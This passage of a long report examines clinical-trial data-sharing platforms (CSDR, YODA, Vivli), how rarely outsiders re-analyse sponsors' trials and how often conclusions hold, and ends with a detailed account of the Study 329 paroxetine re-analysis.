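Researchers requested only a small share of the trials that companies listed. A team at Duke University led by Ann Marie Navar counted every request made through the end of 2015 to CSDR, YODA and SOAR (a platform for Bristol Myers Squibb's data). The platforms listed 3,255 trials, and researchers had requested 505 of them, or 15.5 percent (Proffitt, *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases*). They had requested about a quarter of the available phase III trials (356), which are the large late-stage studies that usually support a drug's approval (HealthLeaders, *Study*, 2016).

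Researchers have requested a far larger share of YODA's Johnson & Johnson trials, with 183 of 270 requested by August 2018 and 89.5 percent of 459 by April 2024, according to Ross (2024), in *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*. But Ross and colleagues explain that Johnson & Johnson prepares many trials only after someone asks for them, and YODA lists them afterward. A trial that interests nobody may never be listed, so the percentage would be high even if overall demand were low. Large projects also inflate the percentage, because a single team pooling results can mark dozens of trials as requested without checking any of their published claims. A quarter of YODA's requests covered eight trials or more.

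The platforms publish running totals of requests by outcome. The table gives figures for CSDR as of 1 April 2024, for YODA as of 19 April 2024 and for Vivli as of 1 October 2026.

| | CSDR | YODA | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests submitted | 757 | 385 | 2,233 |
| Approved | 484 | 368 | 1,054 |
| Rejected or denied | 91, including advice to resubmit | 2 | 281 |
| Withdrawn | 85 before approval | 11, including closed requests | 865 |
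| Publications | 132 | 119 | 646 |

Vivli's categories overlap, so their counts should not be added together. On the same date, Vivli reported 1,099 signed data use agreements, more than its 1,054 approved requests. Dividing the 646 publications by the number of approvals would not give a success rate, because one project may produce several papers and recent projects have had little time to produce any.

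Clinical Study Data Request's *Metrics* (2024) counts the proposals that remained at each stage. Of the 757 submitted, 593 passed the initial checks. The panel approved 484, researchers and sponsors signed contracts for 384, and the data became available for 374. By April 2024, 129 had led to publications, about one in six of those submitted, and publication was still expected for another 47.

Formal refusals explain little of the early loss. The portal recorded 24 proposals that did not meet its requirements and two that raised a conflict of interest or competitive risk. In 134 other cases, the researchers withdrew or stopped replying. Some presumably lost interest. Others may have learned that the sponsor could not or would not supply what they needed, which would make their withdrawals refusals in effect. Ross and colleagues attribute most withdrawals at YODA to gaps in the data or the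 limits of the secure platform. It is similarly unclear how many of Vivli's 865 withdrawals were effectively refusals.

Sponsors refused much more often when researchers asked about trials that were not on CSDR's list. By September 2022 researchers had enquired about roughly 1,800 such trials, and sponsors had turned down 1,034. GSK agreed to 216 of 303 enquiries, while Astellas agreed to 10 of 99 and Eisai to 6 of 67. Researchers refused at this stage never wrote a proposal, so the panel's rejections do not include them. A platform can therefore truthfully report that its panel approves most proposals even if sponsors turn down most enquiries about unlisted trials.

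The number of publications from these platforms has grown quickly in recent years. Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) reported that YODA had 431 approved proposals and 157 publications at the start of 2025. By January 2026 it had 215 publications from 166 projects, according to Yale School of Public Health. Vivli's growth is more striking, since a search of its records found no papers published by the end of 2019. But these totals don't separate re-analyses from other work.

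### Three re-analyses in 89 publications

Anthony, Pellen and colleagues (2021), in *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use*, separated re-analyses from other uses of the data. They searched CSDR, YODA and Vivli for journal articles that used the platforms' data and were published by the end of 2019, and found 89. Of these, 48 were secondary analyses that asked new questions, 34 were meta-analyses (which pool several trials), four dealt with research methods, and only three were re-analyses. Two of the three came from CSDR, including the re-analysis of GSK's Study 329. The third came from YODA, whose list of publications includes a reproduction of SMART-AF, a trial of a Johnson & Johnson heart catheter.

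Anthony and colleagues recorded 2,123 randomised trials on CSDR and 334 on YODA around that time. If each trial had produced one published claim, three re-analyses would give a checking rate of about 0.1 percent, or one claim in 800. The true rate could be somewhat higher, since some listed trials had no published claim to check and some re-analysts may have obtained their data elsewhere. The platforms had also been open for only about six years. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, about 99 percent of the claims would be unchecked.

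The strict definition leaves out some real checking. The two reviews of Medtronic's bone-growth protein that YODA commissioned were meant to test the company's claims, but the definition excludes them because they were meta-analyses. A team that pools trials may also compare each file with the published article first, and mention the comparison only if something is wrong. Usage records do not capture these comparisons, or completed re-analyses that teams could not get published.

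There was more interest in checking at the proposal stage. Applicants for the first 100 YODA projects could name several purposes, and 24 said they wanted to validate earlier research on a treatment's effectiveness or safety, while 57 planned new research on effectiveness or safety and 45 planned a meta-analysis. Yet YODA accounted for only one of the three published re-analyses that Anthony and colleagues found, against 19 meta-analyses. Some of the 24 projects were probably unfinished in 2019, and others may have used "validation" more loosely, for example to mean testing whether a finding from one trial also appeared in another. The stated purpose of a request is therefore a poor guide to how much checking will result.

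Navar's team applied a narrower test and found fewer plans. Five of the proposals with signed agreements were for re-analyses of a trial's primary endpoint, the outcome on which its main claim rests. One had led to a publication by early 2016, with results that contradicted the original article.

### Who publishes from the shared trials, and what they publish

The people who ran the trials on YODA's list wrote most of the papers based on them. In *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, a study presented in 2025, Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues followed 294 Johnson & Johnson trials and found 1,699 later publications that used the trials' patient-level data. The original investigators wrote 1,169 of these, or 68.8 percent.

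The other 530 papers are not a count of outside checks either, because the study sorted papers into pooled and secondary analyses, with no separate category for re-analyses. YODA had recorded only 157 publications by the start of 2025, so most of the 530 must have used data obtained in some other way, perhaps by working with the company or the original investigators. The study, whose authors include YODA's leaders and Johnson & Johnson employees, concluded that data sharing through YODA had "fostered substantial scholarship", but many of the papers might have existed without YODA.

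Outsiders who get data do not always carry out the analysis they proposed. *Assessment of Concordance Between Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project Data Requests*, by Vazquez, Ross and colleagues, compared 48 YODA requests with the resulting articles. None of the pairs matched fully. The most common reason was that the article used fewer trials than the team had requested, which is often harmless because a file may lack a variable or a trial may turn out not to fit. The broad statistical approach stayed the same in 39 pairs, but the primary endpoints matched fully in only 31.

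The remaining 17 pairs deserve more attention. Some teams may only have added an outcome, but critics accuse sponsors of changing outcomes after seeing the data, and a sponsor can easily make the same accusation against a re-analyst who does so without explanation. Vazquez and colleagues recommend that authors explain any departure from their request and that peer reviewers compare the request with the manuscript. Reviewers can do this for YODA projects because YODA posts its proposals. In their 2018 overview, Ross and colleagues reported that all the projects submitted for publication described the analyses in their proposals. The later comparison, which shares several authors with the overview, is more detailed and should replace that finding.

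### Why so few researchers checked

Panel refusals cannot be the main reason re-analyses were rare, because YODA had rejected only two of 385 requests by April 2024 and re-analyses were still not common there. Refusals matter more at the earlier stage, when a company decides whether to open a trial to requests at all. The excluded trials are often new ones, which are the most useful to check because doctors are just beginning to rely on their claims.

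Delay is part of the problem, but paperwork causes less of it than the rules on when a trial's data become eligible for sharing. Among CSDR proposals submitted in 2021, the four for which the portal reported a total time took an average of five and a half months from submission to access, which is slow but tolerable for a project that may last a year or two. Waiting several years for a cancer trial to finish its follow-up is worse, because by then a newer treatment may have made the original claim less interesting to check.

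Many researchers also underestimate the work. Of the first 82 YODA projects to get access, teams abandoned 19 for lack of time or statistical skill. Joseph Ross told Clinical Leader that in the early years many investigators treated the data as an "extra" project and often failed to finish. The platform also had a limited number of places for users, but YODA has since moved to a system that can take everyone, and it now checks each year whether teams are still working. Law and colleagues noted that researchers at CSDR also did not always use the data they had permission to use. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research*, which examined the reuse of data in poorer countries, cites earlier work that attributed low output to data quality, poor documentation and unsuitable study designs.

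Researchers completed 48 secondary analyses and 34 meta-analyses but only three re-analyses, a difference that probably has more to do with what they gain from the work than with its difficulty. The obstacles above reduce the number of finished projects of every kind, so they do not explain the difference. Re-analysts face some extra difficulty because they often lack the sponsor's code, but meta-analysts have to make sense of several trials at once, which is hardly easier.

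Navar said, "Scientists aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work." Confirming an old result is less likely to start a line of research than a new finding about which patients benefit from a drug. Navar called for funding for validation studies and for journals to commit to publishing them whether they confirm or contradict the original. Without that commitment, journals may publish mainly the contradictions, which would make sponsors' claims look less reliable than they are. Ross and colleagues suggested government and charity grants for research on shared data, but doubted that these would be easy to win.

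Re-analyses can attract a lot of attention. Anthony and colleagues scored the 89 papers on their coverage in news, social media and policy documents, and two of the three re-analyses were among the top 20. This weakens the complaint that nobody cares about such work, but it does not help a researcher decide whether to begin a re-analysis. The re-analysis of Study 329 became famous because it overturned the published conclusion, and no team can know in advance that its own work will do the same.

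Most people may expect published claims to hold up when checked. Ross told an audience in 2024 that replication studies using YODA data had supported the original trials. A researcher who believes this has little reason to spend a year on another replication. But his statement rests on very few re-analyses, and Johnson & Johnson funds the project he runs. The belief also tends to persist because people who expect claims to hold do not check them, so few checks are done that could prove them wrong.

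The platforms may have made claims more reliable despite low usage. According to Ross, Johnson & Johnson now conducts all its trials with the intention of sharing the data. Staff who know that outsiders may examine their data could keep better records and avoid analyses that they would struggle to defend. If so, the platform would improve even claims that nobody asks to check, and this effect would not show up in counts of requests or publications.

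## Systematic re-analyses: how often the conclusions held

Usage records show how rarely outsiders check sponsors' claims, but not how the checks turn out. Researchers can study the outcomes by collecting published re-analyses or by carrying out a set of their own, and the results depend heavily on which method they use. A survey of published re-analyses found that 35 percent changed the original interpretation. Three teams requested data from a defined set of trials and re-analysed whatever they received, and none overturned the original conclusions.

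### Re-analyses already in print

Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched MEDLINE, a large index of medical articles, for papers that re-analysed the patient-level data from a published randomised trial to test the same hypothesis. They excluded meta-analyses and studies of new questions. They screened nearly 3,000 articles, read 226 in full, and found 37 re-analyses from more than three decades of research, according to a Stanford news article, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014).

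In 13 of the 37 re-analyses, the re-analysts reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. Nine concluded that more patients should get the treatment, one that fewer should, and three that different patients should. This pattern looks more like the work of trial teams returning to disappointing results than of sceptics looking for exaggerated claims. The authorship is consistent with this, since 32 of the 37 shared at least one author with the original article and only five were by entirely independent authors.

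HCPLive, a medical news site, describes an example of each kind. Investigators reported in 2001 that methotrexate did not help patients with scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. In 2009 they re-analysed their data with a Bayesian method, which they chose because the trial had few patients, and concluded that the drug worked. Investigators who ran a 1989 trial of homeopathy for fibrositis, a painful muscle condition, gave their data to another group. That group analysed pain and sleep separately, rather than as one combined outcome as in the original analysis, and found no benefit.

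The search missed some re-analyses. Timothy Platts-Mills and Christopher Jones wrote to the journal that it had covered only articles that MEDLINE classifies as clinical trials, and had overlooked at least seven re-analyses of a single stroke trial. Ebrahim and Ioannidis (2015), in *Reanalyses of Trial Results*, agreed but said that an unrestricted search would have meant screening 112,330 citations. A simpler search found re-analyses of four more trials, two of which might have changed who gets treated. Adding these four would raise the share that changed a conclusion from 13 of 37 (35 percent) to 15 of 41 (37 percent), so the omission affects the count of re-analyses more than that share.

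Each of the 37 re-analyses was published because someone thought it worth doing and a journal accepted it, so they were not a sample of published trials. They therefore cannot support Conger's statement that as many as a third of published trials could be re-analysed in ways that modify their conclusions. John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, said in Conger's article that the high share of changed conclusions "may be partly an artifact", since re-analyses that merely agree with the original are hard to publish.

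### Requesting the data behind 37 articles

One way around this problem is to start from the trials. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) chose The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which had made data sharing a condition of publishing a trial. They found 37 trials submitted after the policies took effect and published by November 2016. Most were academic, and 26 had no industry funding.

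The team followed each article's instructions for obtaining the data and sent up to three reminders. They received data for 19 trials, with a median wait of four days. Two datasets lacked the information needed for a re-analysis, so the team had usable data for 17 trials, or 46 percent of the trials whose data they requested. They had said in advance that effective policies should produce a rate above 80 percent.

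For the other 18 trials, seven research teams never answered and two stopped answering after agreeing to share. Six refused: two for personal reasons such as sick leave, one because of an embargo, one because it did not endorse the project's aims, and two without giving a reason. The group responsible for another two trials asked for £607 to prepare the data, which Naudet's team declined to pay because others had shared for free. Talks over the last trial were still going on after seven months. Nobody cited patient privacy, the main justification for restricting access on the trial platforms.

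One researcher then repeated each trial's primary analysis exactly as the article described it, and a statistician examined any discrepancy. The results matched fully in 14 of the 17 trials. In a trial of a brief therapy to prevent suicide attempts, the original code treated repeated attempts by one patient as separate observations, although the article described an analysis of first attempts only. Correcting this barely changed the result. A trial of electrical brain stimulation for back pain produced somewhat different estimates, partly because one analysis now included an extra patient, but it still showed no benefit. The team could not check the remaining trial because its article omitted how the figures had been adjusted, and a question to its authors went unanswered. The conclusions held in all 16 trials that the team could check.

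This is reassuring, but the test was narrow because the team applied each article's own method to data that trial staff had already coded and cleaned. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge that such files were unlikely to lead to a different conclusion. They contrast their work with the re-analysis of GSK's Study 329, which started from the case report forms, where trial staff record what happens to each patient.

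This kind of reproduction can be an undemanding test. For *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) sought data for 130 trials from ten leading journals, received them for four, and reproduced the results of all four. In one of these trials, 115 of the 203 patients had missing data, and the original analysis included only the other 88. Repeating that analysis does not show whether excluding the 115 patients affected the result, and the same problem applies to the 33 dropouts in the heart-failure example.

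### Sixty-two trials behind European drug approvals

*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) applied a harder test to more consequential trials. For each new medicine, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a report that identifies the main studies behind the approval. The researchers found 292 such studies for medicines approved on the basis of opinions issued from 2017 to 2019, and drew 62 at random. Drug companies had sponsored all of them. A journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle before the work began, so publication did not depend on the results.

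Data arrived for 10 of the 62 trials. Three came through YODA, one through Vivli, three through remote desktops that the companies monitored, and three by direct transfer. The median wait for these ten was 253 days, and a quarter took more than 469. Some of the delay came from the researchers' own legal department, which had to approve the contracts. YODA did not yet have its three trials when the team first asked in May 2020, and it delivered them in October 2021.

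As in the earlier audits of cancer drugs, the most common reason for not sharing data was that an extension of the trial was unfinished. Some companies also judged that the project lacked scientific merit, although the journal's referees had already approved the protocol.

The ten trials had 23 primary results because several compared more than one dose or had more than one primary outcome. The re-analysis supported the sponsor's conclusion on all 23. Five trials passed at the first attempt, and the other five passed only after further verification.

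Siebert and colleagues report that only 16 percent of the trials were reproducible, because they counted the 52 without data as failures. That is a fair measure of how much outsiders can verify, but it combines trials that can't be checked with trials whose conclusions don't hold up. Only 16 percent of the trials were checked, and the conclusions of all of those were confirmed.

### How to re-analyse a trial without knowing its result

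A re-analyst who knows the published answer may keep adjusting the analysis until it matches, or until it doesn't. Siebert's team reduced this risk by dividing up the work and controlling what each person could see. Other teams could reuse the procedure:

1. One researcher obtains the data and prepares a dossier. It contains the patient-level data, the protocol with all its dated amendments, and the dates when the last patient finished, the sponsor locked the data, and the sponsor learned who had received which treatment.
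2. A second researcher, the re-analyst, receives the dossier but not the article, the study report, the sponsor's statistical analysis plan or its code, and has instructions not to look for them.
3. The re-analyst follows the last version of the protocol before locking and unblinding if the trial was double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor investigators knew who got which treatment. For single-blind and open-label trials, the re-analyst follows the first version, in case the sponsor later switched outcomes.
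4. The re-analyst writes and registers a new analysis plan. Where the protocol is silent, the plan follows international guidelines for trials, and a senior statistician can advise on difficult choices.
5. Two people who did not take part in the re-analysis compare its results with the published ones. They consider statistical significance, the size of the effect and its clinical meaning, then decide whether the conclusion is the same.
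6. If they think it differs, the re-analyst receives the sponsor's analysis plan, lists where the two plans diverge, corrects the discrepancies and runs the analysis again. If the conclusions now agree and the differences in method are acceptable, the trial counts as "reproduced with verification".
7. If the disagreement remains, the senior statistician carries out a separate re-analysis.

The later steps exist because re-analysts also make mistakes. In one trial of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, the re-analyst included six patients who had never been randomised. The files had no clear randomisation list, and the team found the mistake only when it obtained a list two months after requesting it. If the team had not waited, it might have reported the mismatch as the company's error.

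But step six favours the sponsor. The re-analyst moves towards the sponsor's method and tries again only when the first results disagree, so nobody checks whether matching results are a coincidence, for example because two errors cancelled out. A team that reuses the procedure could compare the plans in every case and publish the results from before and after the comparison.

The blinding was also incomplete. As Siebert and colleagues point out, the re-analyst knew that the trials had supported applications for approval and could expect favourable results. Nine of the ten trials were positive. Including some failed trials would make the results harder to guess. One of the two judges had also prepared the dossiers, an overlap that another team could easily avoid.

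### An unfinished sample from the platforms

The same group tried this design on the trial platforms. It drew 62 late-stage trials at random from those listed on Vivli, YODA and CSDR, and by 2022 it had agreement to share the data for 90 percent of them. It never completed the project. Vivli's public record of the request, *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, shows that the researchers withdrew in early 2024. They blamed slow peer review of their plan and delays in signing contracts, and were looking for money to finish.

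By then the first re-analyst had worked through 21 trials: all six from YODA, 15 of the 33 from Vivli, and none of the 22 from CSDR. The conclusions held in 18 of the 21, or 86 percent. That figure is provisional and could rise, because a second statistician had not yet examined the other three. It is also the most direct evidence on how often randomly selected claims from these platforms hold up.

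No larger sample of re-analysed drug trials seems to have followed. *Use of an Open Science Checklist and Reproducibility of Findings*, by Dewi, Rethlefsen and colleagues, describes an experiment at The BMJ and BMJ Open that tests whether a checklist makes submitted papers easier to reproduce. It had enrolled 403 manuscripts by April 2025 but had no results yet. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* covers a sample of 121 meta-analyses. The researchers could attempt 111 re-analyses, 89 of them without help from the original authors. Meta-analysts mostly work from published study results, so a second team seldom needs permission. *Supporting Reanalysis and Reuse of Clinical Trial Data*, which attempts to reproduce one rectal cancer trial, notes that few such independent attempts exist for trials.

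### Changed numbers, changed methods and changed conclusions

A re-analysis can support a trial's conclusion even when its estimates differ from the published ones. In two trials of semaglutide, Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug, the published and re-analysed effects on blood sugar did not match. Where they differed most, they were 1.05 and 0.82, measured as the difference between groups divided by the spread among patients. Siebert's team had decided in advance to look more closely at any gap above 0.10. The judges ruled that both estimates showed a large benefit, so a doctor would draw the same conclusion from either. Novo Nordisk said that nobody could reproduce its exact results from the anonymised data, even with the company's own code, so some of the gap may come from the anonymisation.

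A fixed numerical tolerance would make such rulings less subjective. Naudet and colleagues planned to count any deviation of more than 2 percent as a failure, but they abandoned the rule. In the back-pain trial, one difference on a disability scale went from 0.01 to −0.49, a very large change in percentage terms, yet neither estimate showed a detectable treatment effect. The team used clinical judgment instead and published the old and new estimates side by side so readers can judge for themselves.

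Changes of method are harder to classify. Conger describes a trial of sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject chemicals into bleeding veins in the oesophagus. The original authors concluded that it reduced deaths but did not prevent further bleeding. The re-analysts used a different statistical model and concluded that it prevented further bleeding but did not reduce deaths. Neither team necessarily made a mistake. Among the 37 re-analyses Ebrahim and colleagues collected, the most common differences from the original were in the statistical approach (18) and in how researchers defined or measured the outcome (12).

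A reversal like this is a reason to trust a claim less, because it shows that the answer depends on a choice about which competent analysts disagree. It is not evidence that the sponsor misreported anything, so the 35 percent should not be read as an error rate, even for the trials in that survey.

Conversely, an article can oversell a trial whose numbers are correct. In another esketamine trial, the protocol allowed a formal test of the lower dose only if the higher dose worked. The higher dose failed, but the article still reported a favourable result for the lower dose. It acknowledged that no formal test was possible, yet presented the trial as supportive evidence for the drug. Siebert and colleagues classed this as spin, but still counted the trial among their ten successes because the recomputed results agreed with the published ones.

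The ten successes also concern only primary outcomes. The semaglutide trials tested the drug's effect on body weight, a key secondary outcome, but the sponsor had deleted the weight data during anonymisation, so the team could not check that result.

### Why a third changed in one study and none in the others

Selective publication alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose that 10 of every 100 re-analyses change a conclusion, and that all 10 are published but only 18 of the 90 confirmations are. Then 10 of the 28 published re-analyses, or 36 percent, would report a change. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a true rate of 10 percent could look like the rate Ebrahim's team found.

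Siebert and colleagues found three re-analyses of platform trials published by the end of 2019. Only the re-analysis of SMART-AF reached conclusions similar to the original's. The one of Study 329 contradicted the original article, and the one of the TORCH trial suggested that the original had overestimated the treatment's effect. In the random sample from the same platforms, by contrast, 18 of 21 conclusions held at the first attempt. Three cases are very few, but the lower rate of agreement is what one would expect if people mainly re-analyse trials they already doubt, or mainly publish the disagreements.

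The teams also analyzed the data differently. Naudet's and Bergeat's teams followed the published methods, and Siebert's re-analyst followed the protocol. Many of the re-analysts in the 2014 survey deliberately tried another approach, so they would probably have changed more conclusions than the other teams even if journals had published every re-analysis.

Selection can also work in the sponsors' favour. Naudet and colleagues warn that authors who are confident in their results may share data more readily. If 800 of 1,000 trials had sound conclusions, and sponsors shared data from 20 percent of those but only 5 percent of the rest, outsiders would receive data from 160 sound trials and 10 unsound ones. That is 17 percent of all trials, about the share that Siebert's team obtained, and 94 percent of them would be sound. A team that re-analysed ten of the shared trials would have a better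 than even chance of confirming all ten, even though a fifth of the 1,000 trials had unsound conclusions.

Some evidence suggests that researchers are warier of sharing their data for checks on their results than for other uses. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97 percent of trialists were willing to share data for a meta-analysis and 73 percent for a re-analysis. An investigator also mentioned the risk of "naming and shaming" to Naudet's team.

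Yet researchers sometimes share data that plainly do not support their articles. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* pooled trials of two drugs used to start labour. Eight of 18 trial teams shared their data, and the reviewers excluded three of the eight files because they did not match the published papers. In one file, more than half the patients had duplicated data. *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone* also excluded three of the eight trials with shared data, including one with no evidence of randomisation. The authors did not explain the discrepancies.

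Those three excluded trials averaged about 200 patients, while the median in Siebert's ten was 548, so large company trials may not have the same problems. But these cases show that willingness to share data does not guarantee the data are sound, and that reviewers can find serious faults by inspecting the records before recomputing any result.

A company trial's soundness probably has less effect on whether its data are shared than in the invented example. Many of the refusals Siebert's team received followed general rules, such as the one on unfinished extensions, that apply whether or not a trial is sound. Companies also have a reason to get their primary analyses right, because the US Food and Drug Administration, unlike the EMA, re-analyses trial data itself. Measuring that effect directly would require the data that sponsors withheld.

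### What ten out of ten can rule out

Even without any selection, ten successes are a small number. If the true confirmation rate among shared trials is p, the chance that ten independent checks all succeed is p multiplied by itself ten times. At a true rate of 90 percent, a perfect score would still occur about 35 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent interval excludes rates so low that a perfect score would have a chance of less than 2.5 percent. The lower limit is therefore the rate at which

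p^10 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The result from Siebert's team is thus compatible with a confirmation rate as low as about 69 percent among trials whose sponsors share the data.

This limit does not cover the 52 trials without data. The share of sound conclusions in the whole sample of 62 could be anywhere from 16 percent (10/62), if the conclusions of those 52 trials would all fail, to 100 percent, if they would all hold. The table shows both calculations for each sample.

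| Sample | Trials sampled | Conclusions checked | Conclusions that held | Lower 95% limit for shared trials | Possible range for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 | 16 | 16 | 79% | 43–100% |
| Siebert and colleagues | 62 | 10 | 10 | 69% | 16–100% |
| Bergeat and colleagues | 130 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 3–100% |
| Unfinished platform sample, from Vivli | 62 | 21 | 18 so far | 64% | 29–100% |

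The three completed studies confirmed all 30 conclusions they checked. Pooling them would raise the lower confidence limit to 88 percent, but that figure is at best a rough guide because the trials and methods differ so much, and it would still apply only to trials whose data were shared.

The share of sound conclusions among Siebert's 62 trials would fall below 80 percent only if at least 13 of the 52 unshared trials were wrong. That is a failure rate of one in four, compared with none in the ten trials that the team checked. A gap that wide would require fairly strong selection. The refusals give little reason to suspect this, but they don't rule it out.

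Wider access to data could narrow the range for the whole sample, but more re-analyses of the same few shared trials would not narrow it much. In 2024 The BMJ began requiring authors to deposit patient-level data openly before publication. *Availability of individual patient data* reports that open data were available for none of 32 trials the journal published in 2023 and for 19 of 33 it published in 2025, although another seven articles had repository links that yielded no data. In five other major journals with weaker rules, the rate was at most 5.6 percent. If outsiders re-analysed the 19 open trials and confirmed every conclusion, the share of conclusions that hold across all 33 would be between 58 and 100 percent, a narrower range than for any sample in the table.

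## Case studies: sponsors' claims re-examined under controlled access

Most re-analyses in the systematic samples confirmed the sponsor's conclusion, but the best-known re-analysis of a company trial, that of Study 329, reversed it. The re-analysts gave an unusually full account of how they worked.

### Study 329: paroxetine for adolescents

In 2001 the Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry published a trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, in 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which became GSK in 2000, had run the trial at 12 North American centres. For eight weeks, 93 patients took paroxetine, 95 took imipramine, an older antidepressant, and 87 took a placebo. In the article, the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective".

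Others doubted this almost at once. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi 2015) quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 and judged it a failure because neither drug beat placebo by a statistically significant margin. That year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an account of ghostwriting in medicine, documents released in litigation showed that a writer at a medical communications company had produced every draft of the article. The article's authors deny that it was ghostwritten. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. Doshi had noted in an earlier article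 that the Justice Department called Study 329 "the centerpiece" of that marketing.

People had suspected the problem before the re-analysis. The re-analysts belonged to the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative, which asks sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misreported ones, and encourages outsiders to do so if the sponsors will not. In June 2013, RIAT researchers asked GSK whether it planned to correct any of its trials. GSK gave no sign that it would, and later wrote that it did not agree that the article was "false, fraudulent or misleading".

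A team of seven then took on the work. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) report in *Restoring Study 329* that they sent GSK their analysis plan in October 2013 and that GSK approved it five weeks later. GSK, which had just defended the article, was thus deciding whether its critics could test the article's claims. The team worked through GSK's own remote system, which soon became part of CSDR.

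Much of the material was public before anyone applied for access. GSK had posted the clinical study report on its website under its settlement with New York, and in 2012 it added most of the appendices after Doshi noticed they were missing. The remote system supplied the electronic patient-level data and, after several months of negotiation, the case report forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages.

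#### The efficacy claim

For efficacy, the team followed the trial's own protocol. It specified two primary outcomes: the change in score on the Hamilton depression scale, and the share of patients who responded, defined as a score that fell by at least half or to 8 or below. It also required a test across all three groups before any comparison of one drug with placebo. The company's report and the article omitted that overall test and gave only the paired comparisons.

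Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five. The response rates were 67, 59 and 55 percent, also compatible with chance. The trial was designed to find a difference of 4 points, which its planners considered large enough to matter clinically, but paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6. The standard errors that Le Noury and colleagues report imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points for that advantage. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a 4-point benefit is unlikely.

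The team's efficacy figures matched those in the clinical study report, but the team and the company disagreed over which outcomes counted. The article reported significant results for four outcomes, none of which appeared in the protocol or its amendments. According to the company's report, they came from an analysis plan drawn up about two months before the sponsor learned which patients had received which treatment. The team repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan and never found any.

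The company's report tested 28 outcomes, comparing each of the two drugs with placebo in two versions of the data set, which makes 112 tests. If neither drug had any effect, we would still expect five or six of these tests to be significant by chance, about half of them in a drug's favour. It therefore matters when a sponsor chooses its outcomes, because one that has already seen this many results can nearly always find something to report.

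#### The safety claim

The larger changes concerned harms. The table compares the 2001 article, the company's clinical study report and the re-analysis.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour: article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| All adverse events: article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
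| Company report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Re-analysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |

Part of the increase comes from the re-analysts' inclusion of events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. Much of the rest comes from coding. Using an in-house dictionary, the company had coded events that investigators described as suicidal as "emotional lability". The re-analysts recoded the investigators' original descriptions with the dictionary that regulators and GSK now use. The coders did not know which drug each patient had taken.

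The article further reduced the apparent difference between paroxetine and placebo by how it presented adverse events. It listed only events that affected at least 5 percent of patients, so a problem could be left out if the company had coded it as agitation in one patient and nervousness in another. It also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. That combined category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without headaches and dizziness, the numbers are 61 and 15, or about four to one.

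The article did disclose that 11 patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but added that the treating investigators blamed the drug in only one case. Le Noury and colleagues give a reason to distrust such judgments by describing an investigator who knew that a patient was taking placebo but still called a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment", reasoning that the treatment had not worked.

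Case report forms seem to have played a smaller role in the re-analysis than writers on data sharing often suggest when they use the case to argue that outsiders need them. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, for example, says that access to the forms enabled the team to reclassify events that the company had miscategorised. But the team's counts of 481 adverse events and 11 suicidal patients on paroxetine came from the clinical study report and its appendices, which anyone could download. The forms added 23 adverse events on paroxetine. They were more useful in explaining why patients had left the trial. The re-analysts attributed five of the paroxetine withdrawals during the main phase to suicidality, while the company's report attributed none. Even so, a lawsuit had made most of the decisive evidence public before the team used GSK's system.

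#### Reading 77,000 pages through a periscope

The remote interface, which the team called "the periscope", showed one page of a form at a time and did not let users print, annotate or sort pages. In practice only one person, Joanna Le Noury, could go through the forms, with a colleague's help on ambiguous cases. She checked 93 of the 275 forms, covering the 85 patients whom the company's report listed as withdrawn and eight others who had become suicidal. This took about a thousand hours, so the full set would have taken around 3,000, or a year and a half of full-time work. The forms she checked were missing at least a thousand pages.

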